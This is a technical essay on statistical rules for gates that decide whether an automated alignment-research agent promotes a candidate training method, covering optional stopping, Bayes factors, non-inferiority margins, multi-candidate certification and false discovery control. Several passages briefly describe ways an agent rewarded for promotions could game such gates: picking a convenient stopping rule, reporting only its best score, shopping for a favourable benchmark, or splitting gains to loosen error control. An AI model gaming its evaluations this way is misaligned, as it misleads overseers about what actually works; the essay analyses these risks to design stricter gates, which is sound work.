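David Cox objected at the meeting that a prior like the one in the second row partly prejudges the question, because it makes small effects very improbable. Savage admitted that such priors often misrepresent real opinion, but saw no reason to prefer a method that no prior could justify. An agent that makes small changes to a training recipe should probably expect small effects, so the third row is closer to its situation. In that row, the data are largely inconclusive.

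George Barnard, who first proposed that stopping rules are irrelevant, later limited the claim to choices between fully specified hypotheses. Savage learned the idea from Barnard in 1952 and at first thought it was a scandal.

### What calibration depends on

The psychologist Jeffrey Rouder (2014) defended optional stopping on different grounds. He tested whether posterior odds stay calibrated when the researcher stops at a convenient moment. Odds are *calibrated* if hypotheses favored 10 to 1 are true ten times as often as they are false. Rouder simulated experiments that continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample size reached 25, and the odds remained calibrated.

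Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, give a short proof. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Every dataset at which the experiment would stop with a Bayes factor of $c$ is $c$ times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second. The whole group of these datasets is therefore also $c$ times as probable under the first, whatever the stopping rule.

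PACE's bet is an example. Its multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5 are the ratios 0.75/0.5 and 0.25/0.5, so the money is the Bayes factor comparing the hypothesis that a candidate wins 75% of decisive items with the hypothesis that it wins 50%. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 candidates with no limit on items, and half are real improvements that win 75% of decisive items while half are useless and win 50%. The agent promotes all 500 real ones and about 21 useless ones, so 96% of its promotions are correct, in line with its posterior. If only 100 candidates are real, it promotes all 100 and about 37 useless ones. Only 73% of its promotions are then correct, but an agent that still assumed even prior odds would report 96%.

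De Heide and Grünwald point out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (2017) that few researchers fully believe their priors. Most use default priors, chosen partly for mathematical convenience. When de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use a standard default prior for a coin's bias whether they would accept a bet that this prior makes favourable, most refused.

They then repeated Rouder's simulation with a default Bayesian t-test, but fixed the true effect at a realistic value instead of drawing it from the prior. Calibration was slightly off with a fixed sample size and much worse with optional stopping, where the posterior odds were too high on average when the experiment stopped early. Other default priors depend on the sample size or the sampling plan, so an agent that changes its plan no longer knows which prior to use.

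The default Bayesian t-test still limits false positives under optional stopping, but the default Bayes factor for comparing two proportions does not. That Bayes factor also does not stay calibrated at a fixed effect, and a check like Rouder's is not well defined for it. An agent that compares the rates of harmful answers in two separate sets of conversations is comparing two proportions, so it cannot assume that optional stopping is harmless just because it uses a standard Bayesian package.

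Gelman (2014), who wrote a standard textbook on Bayesian data analysis, holds that the stopping rule matters for both Bayesian inference and model checking. In a comment on Mayo's article, Gelman adds that stopping based on the data makes conclusions more sensitive to errors in the model.

### Missing results and informative stopping

The second step of the argument fails if the agent leaves out results. Suppose it scores an unchanged model five times, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and reports only the best score, 64. A reader who treats 64 as a single measurement will use the likelihood $f_\theta(64)$, which peaks at a true average of 64. The correct likelihood for the best of five scores is

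$$L(\theta) = 5\,f_\theta(64)\,F_\theta(64)^4$$

where $F_\theta(64)$ is the probability that a run scores 64 or less. This factor depends on $\theta$, so it does not cancel, and the peak moves down to about 62. If the agent reports all five scores, a Bayesian can again ignore why it stopped at five. A complete log therefore matters at least as much to a Bayesian as a stopping rule does to other statisticians.

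The step also fails if something besides the recorded data links the moment of stopping to $\theta$. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that the rule must not depend on the statistical model's unknown parameters. Berger and Wolpert give an example in which observations arrive once a second if $\theta$ is 0.49 and once an hour if it is 0.51. The experiment stops at the first observation after one minute. If it ends with 60 observations, the time it took is far more informative about $\theta$ than the observations are. Similarly, if an audit crashes more often when a model gives long, harmful answers, a crash is evidence about the model. Recording arrival times and crashes as data fixes the problem.

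Even when a rule meets the condition, whoever runs the gate may need to restrict its use. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that a Bayesian should care about the rule when their decision policy can influence which rule an experimenter chooses. An agent rewarded for promotions is such an experimenter, because if it knows the gate ignores stopping rules, it can choose the one most likely to get a candidate through.

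### Where the two camps agree

Some Bayes factors also satisfy statisticians who insist on error rates. Suppose the null hypothesis is *simple*, meaning that it fixes the probability of every result, as "the candidate wins exactly half of the decisive items" does. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of the next result $x$ under the null and the alternative, the Bayes factor is multiplied by $p_1(x)/p_0(x)$. Its average multiplier under the null is

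$$\sum_x p_0(x)\,\frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)} = \sum_x p_1(x) = 1$$

The Bayes factor is therefore an e-process, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 under the null is at most 5%. This holds even if the prior on the alternative is badly wrong, although a poor prior makes real improvements harder to detect. In *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle*, Wagenmakers and Gronau (2019) reply to Armitage's objection by arguing that a researcher who waits for a Bayes factor to favour a false alternative will probably wait in vain. The 5% bound does not cover the flat-prior interval, because the interval can exclude zero without the Bayes factor being high.

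An agent that counts only decisive items, as PACE does, has a simple null. It should restrict the alternative to shares above one half, because otherwise a candidate clearly worse than the incumbent would also produce a high Bayes factor.

Frequentists and Bayesians still interpret a Bayes factor of 20 differently. A frequentist concludes that at most 5% of useless candidates reach it. A Bayesian multiplies it by the prior odds, so if one candidate in ten is a real improvement, the posterior probability that this candidate is one is only 69%.

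### Stopping when another experiment costs more than it is worth

A Bayesian who ignores the stopping rule when interpreting data must still decide when to stop. That decision is based on costs and payoffs instead of an error rate. The *value of information* is the expected payoff from deciding after an experiment minus the expected payoff from deciding now. An agent should stop when no further experiment has a value of information above its cost.

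Suppose an agent is deciding whether to promote or drop a new training method that others will build on. Based on past experience, it gives the method a 20% chance of being a real improvement, meaning it beats the old method in 75% of paired training runs. Otherwise the method is useless and wins 50% of them. Promoting a real improvement saves 400 GPU-hours of later work, promoting a useless method wastes 600, and dropping the method saves and wastes nothing in either case. Each pair of runs takes 1 GPU-hour, as it would in Anthropic's August system.

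Promotion has positive expected value if the posterior probability of a real improvement exceeds 60%, since $0.6 \times 400 = 0.4 \times 600$. At 20%, promoting now would lose 400 GPU-hours on average, so the agent should drop the method if it collects no more data. The table shows what the agent gains by committing to a fixed number of pairs before deciding.

| Pairs of runs | Wins needed to promote | Chance of promotion if real | Chance if useless | Expected payoff, GPU-hours | Payoff minus cost |
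|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 24% | 3.1% | 4 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 53% | 5.5% | 16 | 6 |
| 20 | 15 | 62% | 2.1% | 39 | 19 |
| 30 | 21 | 80% | 2.1% | 54 | 24 |
| 40 | 27 | 90% | 1.9% | 63 | 23 |

Running a single pair gains nothing, because even a win would raise the probability only to 27% and the agent would still drop the method. The agent has to compare whole plans, because if it considered only the next experiment, it would stop at once and miss the 30-pair plan, which has a net gain of 24 GPU-hours.

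Deciding after each pair is better still. If the agent continues until the probability of a real improvement is about 98% or about 2%, it runs about 21 pairs on average, for a net gain of roughly 50 GPU-hours. A Bayes factor of 20, which is enough for a 5% test, would raise the probability to only 83%. The agent should keep going at that point because a false promotion would waste so much compute.

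To use this method, the agent needs a realistic prior, the likely size of a real improvement, the cost of each run, and payoffs in the same units as the costs. Errors in the prior or the likely size can reverse the decision. With a prior of 5% instead of 20%, none of the plans in the table is worth its cost. If real improvements win only 60% of pairs, an agent using the 30-pair plan promotes them 18% of the time instead of 80%.

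An automated researcher can keep track of such probabilities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that chose and ran experiments on yeast genes to distinguish between competing hypotheses, then revised each hypothesis's probability. An alignment agent could use earlier candidates to estimate its prior and the usual size of an improvement, if someone had retested a fair sample of them on fresh seeds, including some the agent had dropped. The harm from a false promotion is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how many later methods build on the mistake and how long it takes anyone to notice.

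## Setting thresholds for go, no-go and continue

In the GPU-hours example, the payoffs set the threshold for promotion at a 60% probability of a real improvement. More generally, if a correct promotion gains $G$ and a false one loses $L$, the agent should promote when the probability exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Most gates set a threshold for a test result instead of a probability, but the same costs determine where it should be. Take the safety audit with 1,000 conversations per model and a single test at the end. The test statistic $z$ averages 0 for a useless candidate and 2.95 for one that cuts harmful answers from 20% to 15%. If a share $\pi$ of the candidates are good, the agent's expected payoff is highest when it promotes at

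$$z > \frac{2.95}{2} + \frac{1}{2.95}\,\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,L}{\pi\,G}$$

The table assumes that one candidate in five is good.

| Loss from a false promotion ÷ gain from a correct one | Best threshold for $z$ | Useless candidates promoted | Good candidates missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.48 | 7% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 2.08 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 15 | 2.86 | 0.2% | 47% |

The conventional 5% limit is the best choice here only if a false promotion does about 0.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The ratio is probably well above 0.4 for a method that many later methods will extend.

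Drug developers set a stricter limit when the next step has higher stakes. *Evidence-to-Decision (E2D)* (2026), a framework for early cancer trials, accepts a 20% rate of false advances when the next step is to add patients to the same kind of study. The limit drops to 10% for a randomised trial in the same setting and to 5% for one in patients at an earlier stage of treatment. The framework accepts a 20% chance of discarding a worthwhile treatment at all three steps. An agent could likewise use a lenient threshold for retesting a candidate and a strict one for making it the new incumbent.

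A conventional threshold can also be too strict. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* describes a project team that planned to continue if at least 8 of 40 patients responded to a drug. A simulation of the project's expected net value at different thresholds suggested that 8 was probably too strict.

### Two thresholds and a middle verdict

A single threshold forces the agent to treat a candidate with weak evidence like one that clearly failed. In *Model‐based Drug Development*, Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues (2007) looked for better ways to make such decisions when fewer than 10% of the compounds entering clinical trials reached the market. Thömmes, Sailer and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development*, credit Lalonde with introducing rules that use both the estimated effect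 and its uncertainty. These rules often have two reference values: the *lower reference value*, which is the smallest effect worth having, and the *target value*, which is the effect the developer hopes for.

Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, set out a version that Paul Frewer and colleagues proposed in 2016:

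1. If the team is at least X% confident that the effect exceeds the lower reference value, the verdict is "go".
2. If it is at least Y% confident that the effect is below the target, the verdict is "stop".
3. If both hold, the verdict is "stop".
4. If neither holds, the verdict is "consider".

Their example is an Alzheimer's drug with a lower reference value of 2 points on a cognitive scale and a target of 3. The team requires 70% confidence for a go and 90% for a stop. With 80 patients per group, an estimate above 2.50 means go, one below 1.78 means stop, and anything in between means consider.

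| True effect | Stop | Consider | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 97% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 2 points (lower reference value) | 41% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 points (target) | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Without the "consider" verdict, the rule would need about 240 patients per group, three times as many, to keep the false go rate at 30% and the false stop rate at 10%. But the team still has to decide the "consider" cases, and Thömmes and colleagues warn that this raises the risk of a wrong final conclusion, even after the team reviews further data. In the cancer trial they describe, the designers capped the chance of a "consider" verdict at 30%.

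An agent could apply the rule to the safety audit with a lower reference value of 2 points and a target of 5. It might require 80% confidence for a go and 90% for a stop. *Adaptive Biomarker‐Based Design for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (Serra, Saint‐Hilary and colleagues, 2025) calls these levels conventional.

| Conversations per model | Stop if the lead is below | Go if the lead is above | Chance of "continue" if the true lead is 5 points |
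|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1 points | 5.2 points | 42% |
| 600 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 8% |

An audit of 200 conversations is enough to decide only the extreme cases, so the agent should usually collect more data. Each row assumes that the agent checks the data only once, because repeated chances to say "go" would raise the rate of false "go" decisions. *BOP2-DC* (Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial design that avoids this problem by allowing only "continue" or "no-go" at interim looks and saving "go" and "consider" for the end. To promote candidates early, an agent needs the stricter thresholds of a planned interim design or a betting test.

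Abellan and colleagues suggest that teams state beforehand what further evidence they will use to resolve a "consider" verdict, and how. This matters even more for an agent, which can easily find another benchmark on which its candidate does well. For example, the plan might allow one more batch of conversations and drop the candidate if it still fails to qualify.

### No harm found and harm ruled out

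A gate must also check that a candidate hasn't lost something valuable, such as its ability to follow instructions. Many gates pass a candidate if they find no statistically significant loss. A small, noisy test will rarely detect such a loss, so candidates pass more easily when the agent measures less.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, compare this rule with one that requires evidence of safety. Let $\hat{D}$ be the measured change in score, $\sigma$ its standard error, $\varepsilon$ the largest acceptable loss, and $z$ the threshold of the test (1.645 for a one-sided 5% test). The two rules are

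$$\text{no harm found: } \hat{D} + z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{harm ruled out: } \hat{D} - z\sigma \ge -\varepsilon$$

Statisticians call the second rule a *non-inferiority test* and $\varepsilon$ its *margin*. Suppose a candidate's true loss is 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The first rule passes it 56% of the time, and the second passes it 0.08% of the time.

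The gap widens when a gate checks many abilities at once. In one simulation, the candidate lost 2.2 points on one of 32 groups of test items, where the limit was 2.0. A gate that tested for significant harm released it in 99.7% of trials, compared with 93% when there was only one group. The rate rose because the gate used a stricter significance level for each group to allow for 32 tests, which made harm harder to detect. The non-inferiority gate released the candidate in 2.6% of trials. It needs no such correction, because a harmful candidate can pass only if the test on its failing group wrongly passes it.

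The drawback is that many harmless candidates also fail. When Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real image-recognition models, it kept the old model in every run because there wasn't enough data to certify any of the new ones.

### What the August capability check allowed

Anthropic's August system used the first kind of rule. It tested every trained model on 300 questions from MMLU (general knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). A method failed only if the 95% interval around its score on any of the three tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

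That standard is even more lenient than requiring no significant difference. If two models are equally good, the new one's interval falls entirely below the old one's only about 0.3% of the time. The check therefore almost never rejects a harmless method, but it misses substantial losses. According to Chen and colleagues, a method passes unless its score drops by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. If the untrained model followed 80% of the instructions and the trained one really followed 70%, the trained one would pass about two-thirds of the time.

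Instruction-following fell in all ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported. The drop was between 9.5 and 12 points for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. With 200 items per model, the standard error of a difference is at most 5 points, so a one-sided 5% test would have flagged each of these five drops. The ten results aren't independent, since the runs used only five different models and the same 200 prompts, but drops of this size on five failures are hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

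To rule out a 3-point loss, the check would have needed far more items. If the two models answer separate samples of $n$ items each and both score around 60%, the number needed for 80% power with a 95% interval is

$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 \times 7.85}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

This assumes that the candidate has lost nothing. If its true loss is 1 point, the agent needs about 9,400 items to show that the loss is below 3 points.

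Testing both models on the same items reduces the number of items needed. If the models disagree on a share $d$ of items, $d$ replaces $2p(1-p)$ in the sample-size formula.

| Loss to rule out | Separate items | Same items, 24% disagreement | Same items, 5% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,700 | 18,800 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 2,100 | 440 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 750 | 160 |
| 10 points | 380 | 190 | 40 |

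The 5% column matches what *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) found on IFEval when comparing models with their compressed versions. Safety training probably changes more answers than compression does, so the 24% column may be closer for the August methods. Even at 24%, 200 shared items would have been enough to rule out a 10-point loss, and the five methods with the largest drops would have failed that test.

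Singh also checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original. None had stated a margin in advance, and none had released the item-by-item results that a reader would need to test the claim. Equal scores can also hide changes. Among 145 comparisons in which both models had exactly the same accuracy, 128 involved models that got different items right. (Singh's sample sizes are meant to rule out both a gain and a loss beyond the margin with 80% power. By my calculation the formula achieves 80% only for ruling out a loss, and about 60% for both.)

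An agent could keep using the quick check for all methods and save the non-inferiority test, which takes thousands of items, for the few it is about to promote. The August check used 300 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set.

### Two winners at the refusal limit

The refusal check in the week-long searches was lenient in the same way, since it compared only the lower end of a model's interval with the limit. A judge rated refusals of harmless requests from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. Refusing more requests is the easiest way to make a model look safer, so this check constrained many submissions.

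| Search | Limit | Winner's rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model | 1.024 | 1.047 | 1.024 to 1.071 |
| 72-billion-parameter model | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.004 to 1.030 |

Both winners' ratings were over the limit, and the models passed only because the ratings were uncertain. The 72-billion-parameter model passed by 0.001, and the other had no margin. A non-inferiority test at the same limits would have rejected both.

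Even so, the winners may not have refused too much. An average of 1.015 over 548 conversations could come from eight conversations rated 2 and the rest rated 1, which most developers would accept in return for a much safer model. If Chen and colleagues had decided beforehand that anything up to 1.05 was acceptable, the 72-billion-parameter winner would have comfortably passed a non-inferiority test, while the other winner would have failed. That margin should be based on a judgement about how much refusal is tolerable. Without a margin, the verdict depended on how precisely the audit measured a tiny difference.

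### Accept, none better or undecided

An agent often tests several candidates at once and must decide whether to promote any of them. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate called BranchCert for this decision. It returns "accept" for a named candidate, "none better" if no candidate meets the requirements, or "undecided" if the budget runs out first, in which case the incumbent stays. A wrong "accept" and a wrong "none better" each have a probability of at most α/2.

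In the main experiment, a language model called Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own instructions. A candidate had to beat the incumbent by at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 points on 1,500 general knowledge questions. The second requirement is a non-inferiority margin. With eight candidates and the incumbent, a full evaluation takes 27,000 scores. BranchCert tries to decide with fewer:

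1. It puts the tasks in a random order that all the candidates share. The incumbent attempts a task only when the first candidate reaches it, and its score then serves for every comparison.
2. After each score, it updates a confidence sequence for each candidate's lead over the full set of tasks. Since the set is finite, little uncertainty remains once most of the tasks are done.
3. It accepts a candidate when the lower limits of its leads meet both requirements, and excludes one when an upper limit falls short of either.
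4. If it has excluded every candidate, it returns "none better".

Accepting a candidate takes stronger evidence than excluding one. Any of the eight candidates could be promoted wrongly, so at α = 5% the bet in favour of a candidate must multiply its stake by 320. A wrong "none better" result can occur only if the gate excludes a good candidate on one of two requirements, so a factor of 80 is enough to exclude.

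BranchCert also uses the scores from earlier rounds. If most earlier versions solved a problem, it predicts that the new candidate will too, and bets only on the difference between the prediction and the result. A poor prediction increases the number of scores the gate needs but doesn't raise its error rate.

Wang and colleagues recorded six runs of eight rounds each and replayed every round with eight different task orders. BranchCert read 19.4% of the scores on average and made no wrong decisions in the 384 replays. Without predictions, it read 23.2%, and a version that assumed the best and worst possible values for all unread scores needed 39.9%. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was "none better".

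A gate that ran far fewer tests did badly on the same rounds. It promoted the first candidate that beat the incumbent on three mathematics problems without doing worse on a few control questions, and in 58% of replays it accepted a candidate that did not meet the requirements. With 30 problems, it did so in 77% of replays, probably because ties, which counted as failures, are less common on 30 problems than on three. When this gate controlled its own runs, it promoted 22 candidates, 18 of which did not meet the requirements, and accuracy in mathematics ended 0.8 points below where it started. Accuracy rose by 11.2 points with BranchCert, after only three promotions, and by 5.3 points with full evaluation, because the same budget covered 4 rounds instead of 12. Each gate had only three runs, so the differences in final accuracy are uncertain.

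The guarantee covers the recorded scores on a fixed set of tasks. When Wang and colleagues generated the answers again, about 6% of the scores changed, even with settings meant to remove randomness. On 500 fresh mathematics problems, the final instructions raised scores by an average of 4.9 points across the six recorded runs, but nearly half of that gain came from one run. Losses within the margin can also add up, because every promoted candidate may lose 2 points relative to the version before it. Five promotions could therefore lower the general knowledge score by 10 points. The August check avoided this by always comparing methods with the untrained model.

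BranchCert would save less in the August system, where each candidate needs half an hour of training before it can produce any scores. The three verdicts would still help, because an agent that records every unpromoted candidate as a failure cannot tell later which ideas it tested properly and which it ran out of budget to judge.

### Dropping candidates early

To save training time as well, an agent has to drop candidates before they finish training. *Successive halving*, a common method, gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest, and repeats until one is left.

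The first cut is the riskiest because it uses the least data. Suppose 15 of 16 candidates would score 60% in the long run and the other 66%. If the agent tests each on 25 items and keeps the top eight, it drops the best candidate about 27% of the time. With 100 items each, the risk falls to about 12%.

Successive halving also picks a winner even when no candidate is worth promoting. In tests on public benchmark results, Wang and colleagues found that at least 75% of its decisions were wrong, compared with under 2% for BranchCert. This was a hard test, with ten candidates all about as good as the incumbent and a required gain of only 2 points. Successive halving was also not designed for this task, since it looks for the best candidate without checking whether that candidate meets a requirement. An agent can use it to choose which candidates to test, as long as a separate gate decides on promotion.

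More test items don't help if the budget is training time and the methods' learning curves cross. Suppose one method's error rate is $40\%\times t^{-0.1}$ and another's is $45\%\times t^{-0.2}$, where $t$ is 1 after a tenth of the training and 10 at the end. The first method leads by 5 points at the first check, but the curves cross after about a third of the training, and the second method finishes 3.4 points ahead. An agent that drops the method with the higher error rate at the first check will lose the one that would have finished ahead, even if it measures both error rates perfectly.

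To estimate how often it drops candidates by mistake, the agent can train a random sample of the dropped ones to the end. If none of 20 overtakes the candidates it kept, the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 14%. This requires 20 full training runs, but without them the agent has no data on these mistakes.

### What a plateau rule can infer

A plateau rule ends a run when the best score has stopped improving. In the week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model, the agents made 112 more submissions over 80 hours after their best one. They had 96 GPUs available during that time, so a perfect stopping rule could have freed 7,680 GPU-hours. On the 32-billion-parameter model, they made 41 more submissions after their best one.

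Every search has a last winner, and by definition no later submission beats it, so only the number of later submissions can be informative. Even that number is less surprising than it looks. If the agents had stopped making progress, so that every submission was equally likely to be the best, the chance that the last 41 of 340 would not include the best would be 299/340, or 88%. For the last 112 of 227, it would be 51%. Both searches had in fact improved over time, which makes the 112-submission wait on the larger model more informative. Still, a wait that long is consistent with each new submission having up to a 2.6% chance of setting a new best score. At that rate, another 112 submissions would produce an improvement with 95% probability.

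A rule that ended a search whenever the best score rose by less than 10% in two days would have saved at least 32 of the 80 hours on the larger model. The same rule would have stopped the search on the smaller model at the end of the third day, before the agents found the winner, because the best score had risen by only about 7% since the end of the first day. A 5% rule would have let that search continue, but two runs are too little evidence to choose between 5% and 10%.

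A plateau shows that one way of searching has stopped producing improvements, but a better method may still exist. In one sycophancy experiment, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The agents tried more methods than in any other version of the experiment but never closed more than 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more kind of training objective raised the best result to 18.7%, and removing the restrictions raised it to 26.4%. The gates can also create a plateau. On the 72-billion-parameter model, twelve rejected submissions scored higher than the winner, and all had failed the refusal check.

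A better reason to stop is that the compute would do more good elsewhere. In the ten main August runs, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. If several alignment failures need work, four short runs on different ones would probably achieve more than one long run. If there is only one problem, the agents could respond to a plateau by changing how they search. Chen and colleagues tried this on sycophancy by accepting only proposals that a judge model rated as surprising, and the best score was higher than in the unrestricted run. But the resulting model did worse in simulated conversations, so the higher benchmark score was not a reliable sign of progress.

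## Controlling errors over a long series of decisions

Most of the gates described so far limit the risk of error on one candidate. The agents in Anthropic's August system produced about 160 methods for each alignment failure. A gate with a low error rate on each method can still produce several errors over 160 methods.

### Three kinds of guarantee

With a 5% limit on the false-positive rate of each decision, about five of 100 useless candidates still pass. The chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

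Under a *familywise* guarantee, the probability of even one false promotion in the whole run is at most α. The simplest way to get this guarantee is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests.

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false promotions among all promotions. If $R$ is the number of promotions in a run and $V$ the number of false ones, then

$$\text{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R, 1)}\right]$$

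Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in 1995, along with a procedure to control it. The procedure sorts the $n$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $\alpha k/n$, and accepts the first $k$ candidates.

The table compares the three guarantees for 100 candidates, ten of which are good. A single test at the 5% level would detect each good one with 80% probability.

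| Guarantee at 5% | Level of each test | Good candidates promoted | Useless candidates promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per decision | 5% | 8 | 4.5 |
| False discovery rate | about 0.17% | 3.3 | 0.16 |
| Familywise | 0.05% | 2.1 | 0.05 |

All three rows use the same amount of data. With the familywise correction, the agent would need 2.8 times as much data per candidate to get back to 80% power.

Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, report that familywise control is common in clinical trials, which test few hypotheses and are regulated. FDR control suits a search for leads, and Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, recommend it for picking out promising candidates before more extensive follow-up. In a run with no good candidates, the two error rates are equal, because any promotion makes the share of false promotions 100%.

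The FDR is an average over many runs, and false findings can arrive in clusters. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, Javanmard and Montanari (2015) simulated correlated tests in which a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure kept the FDR below 5%. Yet the average number of false findings, divided by the average number of all findings, reached 45%. The false findings must have been concentrated in a few runs, with few or none in most.

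An agent can also lower the share of its promotions that are false by splitting one real improvement into ten small, easily proved ones. This gives it ten true promotions, so the rule allows more false ones elsewhere. Requiring a minimum gain for each promotion makes this harder.

### What a chain of gates does

An agent can also put every candidate that passes one gate through another, using fresh data each time. Suppose it starts with 1,000 candidates, of which 10% are good, and each gate has 80% power and a 5% error rate.

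| | Good candidates left | Useless candidates left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one gate | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| After two gates | 64 | 2 | 97% |
| After three gates | 51 | 0.1 | 99.8% |

The second gate removes nearly all the false promotions but also rejects another 16 good candidates. By the third gate, the agent has lost almost half of the good candidates, and that gate raises their share of the remaining pool by only about 3 percentage points.

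The rarer good candidates are, the more a second gate helps. If only 1% are good, they make up 14% of the candidates that pass one gate and 72% of those that pass two. Robertson and colleagues simulated 1,000 tests in which 1% of the effects were real, and uncorrected testing at 5% had an FDR of 65%. Each useless hypothesis had only about a 1.6% chance of passing, because it was slightly worse than no effect.

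Two gates waste some information, because the second doesn't use the data from the first. One test on the combined data, at the same overall error rate of 0.25%, would keep 76 good candidates instead of 64, but it would need twice the original amount of data for every candidate. With two gates, only 125 of the 1,000 candidates need a second batch, so the whole process uses 44% less data.

These figures assume that luck at one gate doesn't carry over to the next. Suppose a third of the 45 useless candidates passed the first gate by exploiting a flaw in the benchmark, and the second gate has the same flaw. All 15 would pass again, and the share of good candidates after two gates would be about 80% instead of 97%. New test items wouldn't help, but a different benchmark might. If the candidates had instead passed because of a lucky random seed, new training runs might help.

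### When nobody knows how many tests there will be

Bonferroni needs the number of tests in advance, and Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values at once. An agent in an open-ended run has neither, since it must decide on each candidate before it can propose the next. Statisticians call this *online* testing. The agent may also collect the data for each test sequentially, a combination Robertson and colleagues call "doubly sequential".

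*Alpha-spending* controls the familywise error rate even when the number of tests isn't known in advance. It tests candidate $t$ at level $\alpha\gamma_t$, where the agent fixes the shares $\gamma_1, \gamma_2, \dots$ beforehand and they add up to at most 1, for example $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$. The levels fall quickly, so a good idea that comes late in the run has almost no chance of passing.

Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed *alpha-investing* in 2008 to avoid this. The agent starts with a budget of, say, 5%. A test at level $\alpha_t$ reduces the budget by $\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)$ if the candidate fails, while a promotion adds 5 percentage points. Four failed tests at the 1% level leave 0.96%, too little for a fifth at that level. If the fourth candidate had passed instead, the agent would have almost 7%. The agent can therefore keep testing indefinitely if it promotes enough candidates,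 but a long stretch of failures uses up the budget, a problem statisticians call alpha death. The original rule controls only the ratio of the average number of false findings to the average number of findings, not the FDR itself.

Javanmard and Montanari's LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries", does control the FDR. It multiplies the alpha-spending level by the number of promotions so far plus one:

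$$\alpha_t = \alpha\,\gamma_t\,(R_{t-1}+1)$$

With p-values, LOND needs independent or positively related tests. To allow for any kind of dependence, the agent must divide the level by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1t$, which is 5.6 by the 150th candidate. Javanmard and Montanari tried this stricter version on the activity of 12,600 genes in 102 men with and without prostate cancer. It flagged 203 genes, all among the 459 that the corresponding Benjamini–Hochberg procedure flagged using all the p-values at once.

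Xu and Ramdas removed the penalty by using e-values. Their version, e-LOND, promotes a candidate if its e-value $E_t$ is at least $1/\alpha_t$, and it controls the FDR under any dependence between candidates. The proof is short:

1. If a useless candidate passes, then $\alpha_t E_t$ is at least 1.
2. The run then has at least $R_{t-1}+1$ promotions, so this candidate adds at most $1/(R_{t-1}+1)$ to the false share. That is no more than $\alpha_t E_t/(R_{t-1}+1)$, which equals $\alpha\gamma_t E_t$.
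3. For a useless candidate, $E_t$ averages at most 1, so it adds at most $\alpha\gamma_t$ on average. The shares $\gamma_t$ add up to at most 1, so the total is at most α.

The table gives the e-value that a candidate needs at α = 5%, if the agent has promoted one candidate in ten so far. The first two columns of thresholds use $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$. The last column assumes a limit of 150 candidates, so the agent can give each one the same share.

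| Candidate | Earlier promotions | Alpha-spending | e-LOND | e-LOND, at most 150 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 40 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 10th | 1 | 2,200 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| 50th | 5 | 51,000 | 8,500 | 500 |
| 100th | 10 | 202,000 | 18,400 | 273 |
| 150th | 15 | 453,000 | 28,300 | 188 |

An uncorrected test needs an e-value of only 20, but reaching the higher thresholds takes less extra data than their size might imply, because evidence multiplies. If a candidate wins 60% of the decisive items and the test uses the best stake, a typical run reaches 20 after about 150 decisive items, 188 after 260, 3,000 after 400 and 453,000 after 650. An agent can collect this much data if it can generate more conversations, but not if it is limited to a fixed benchmark with 48 decisive items.

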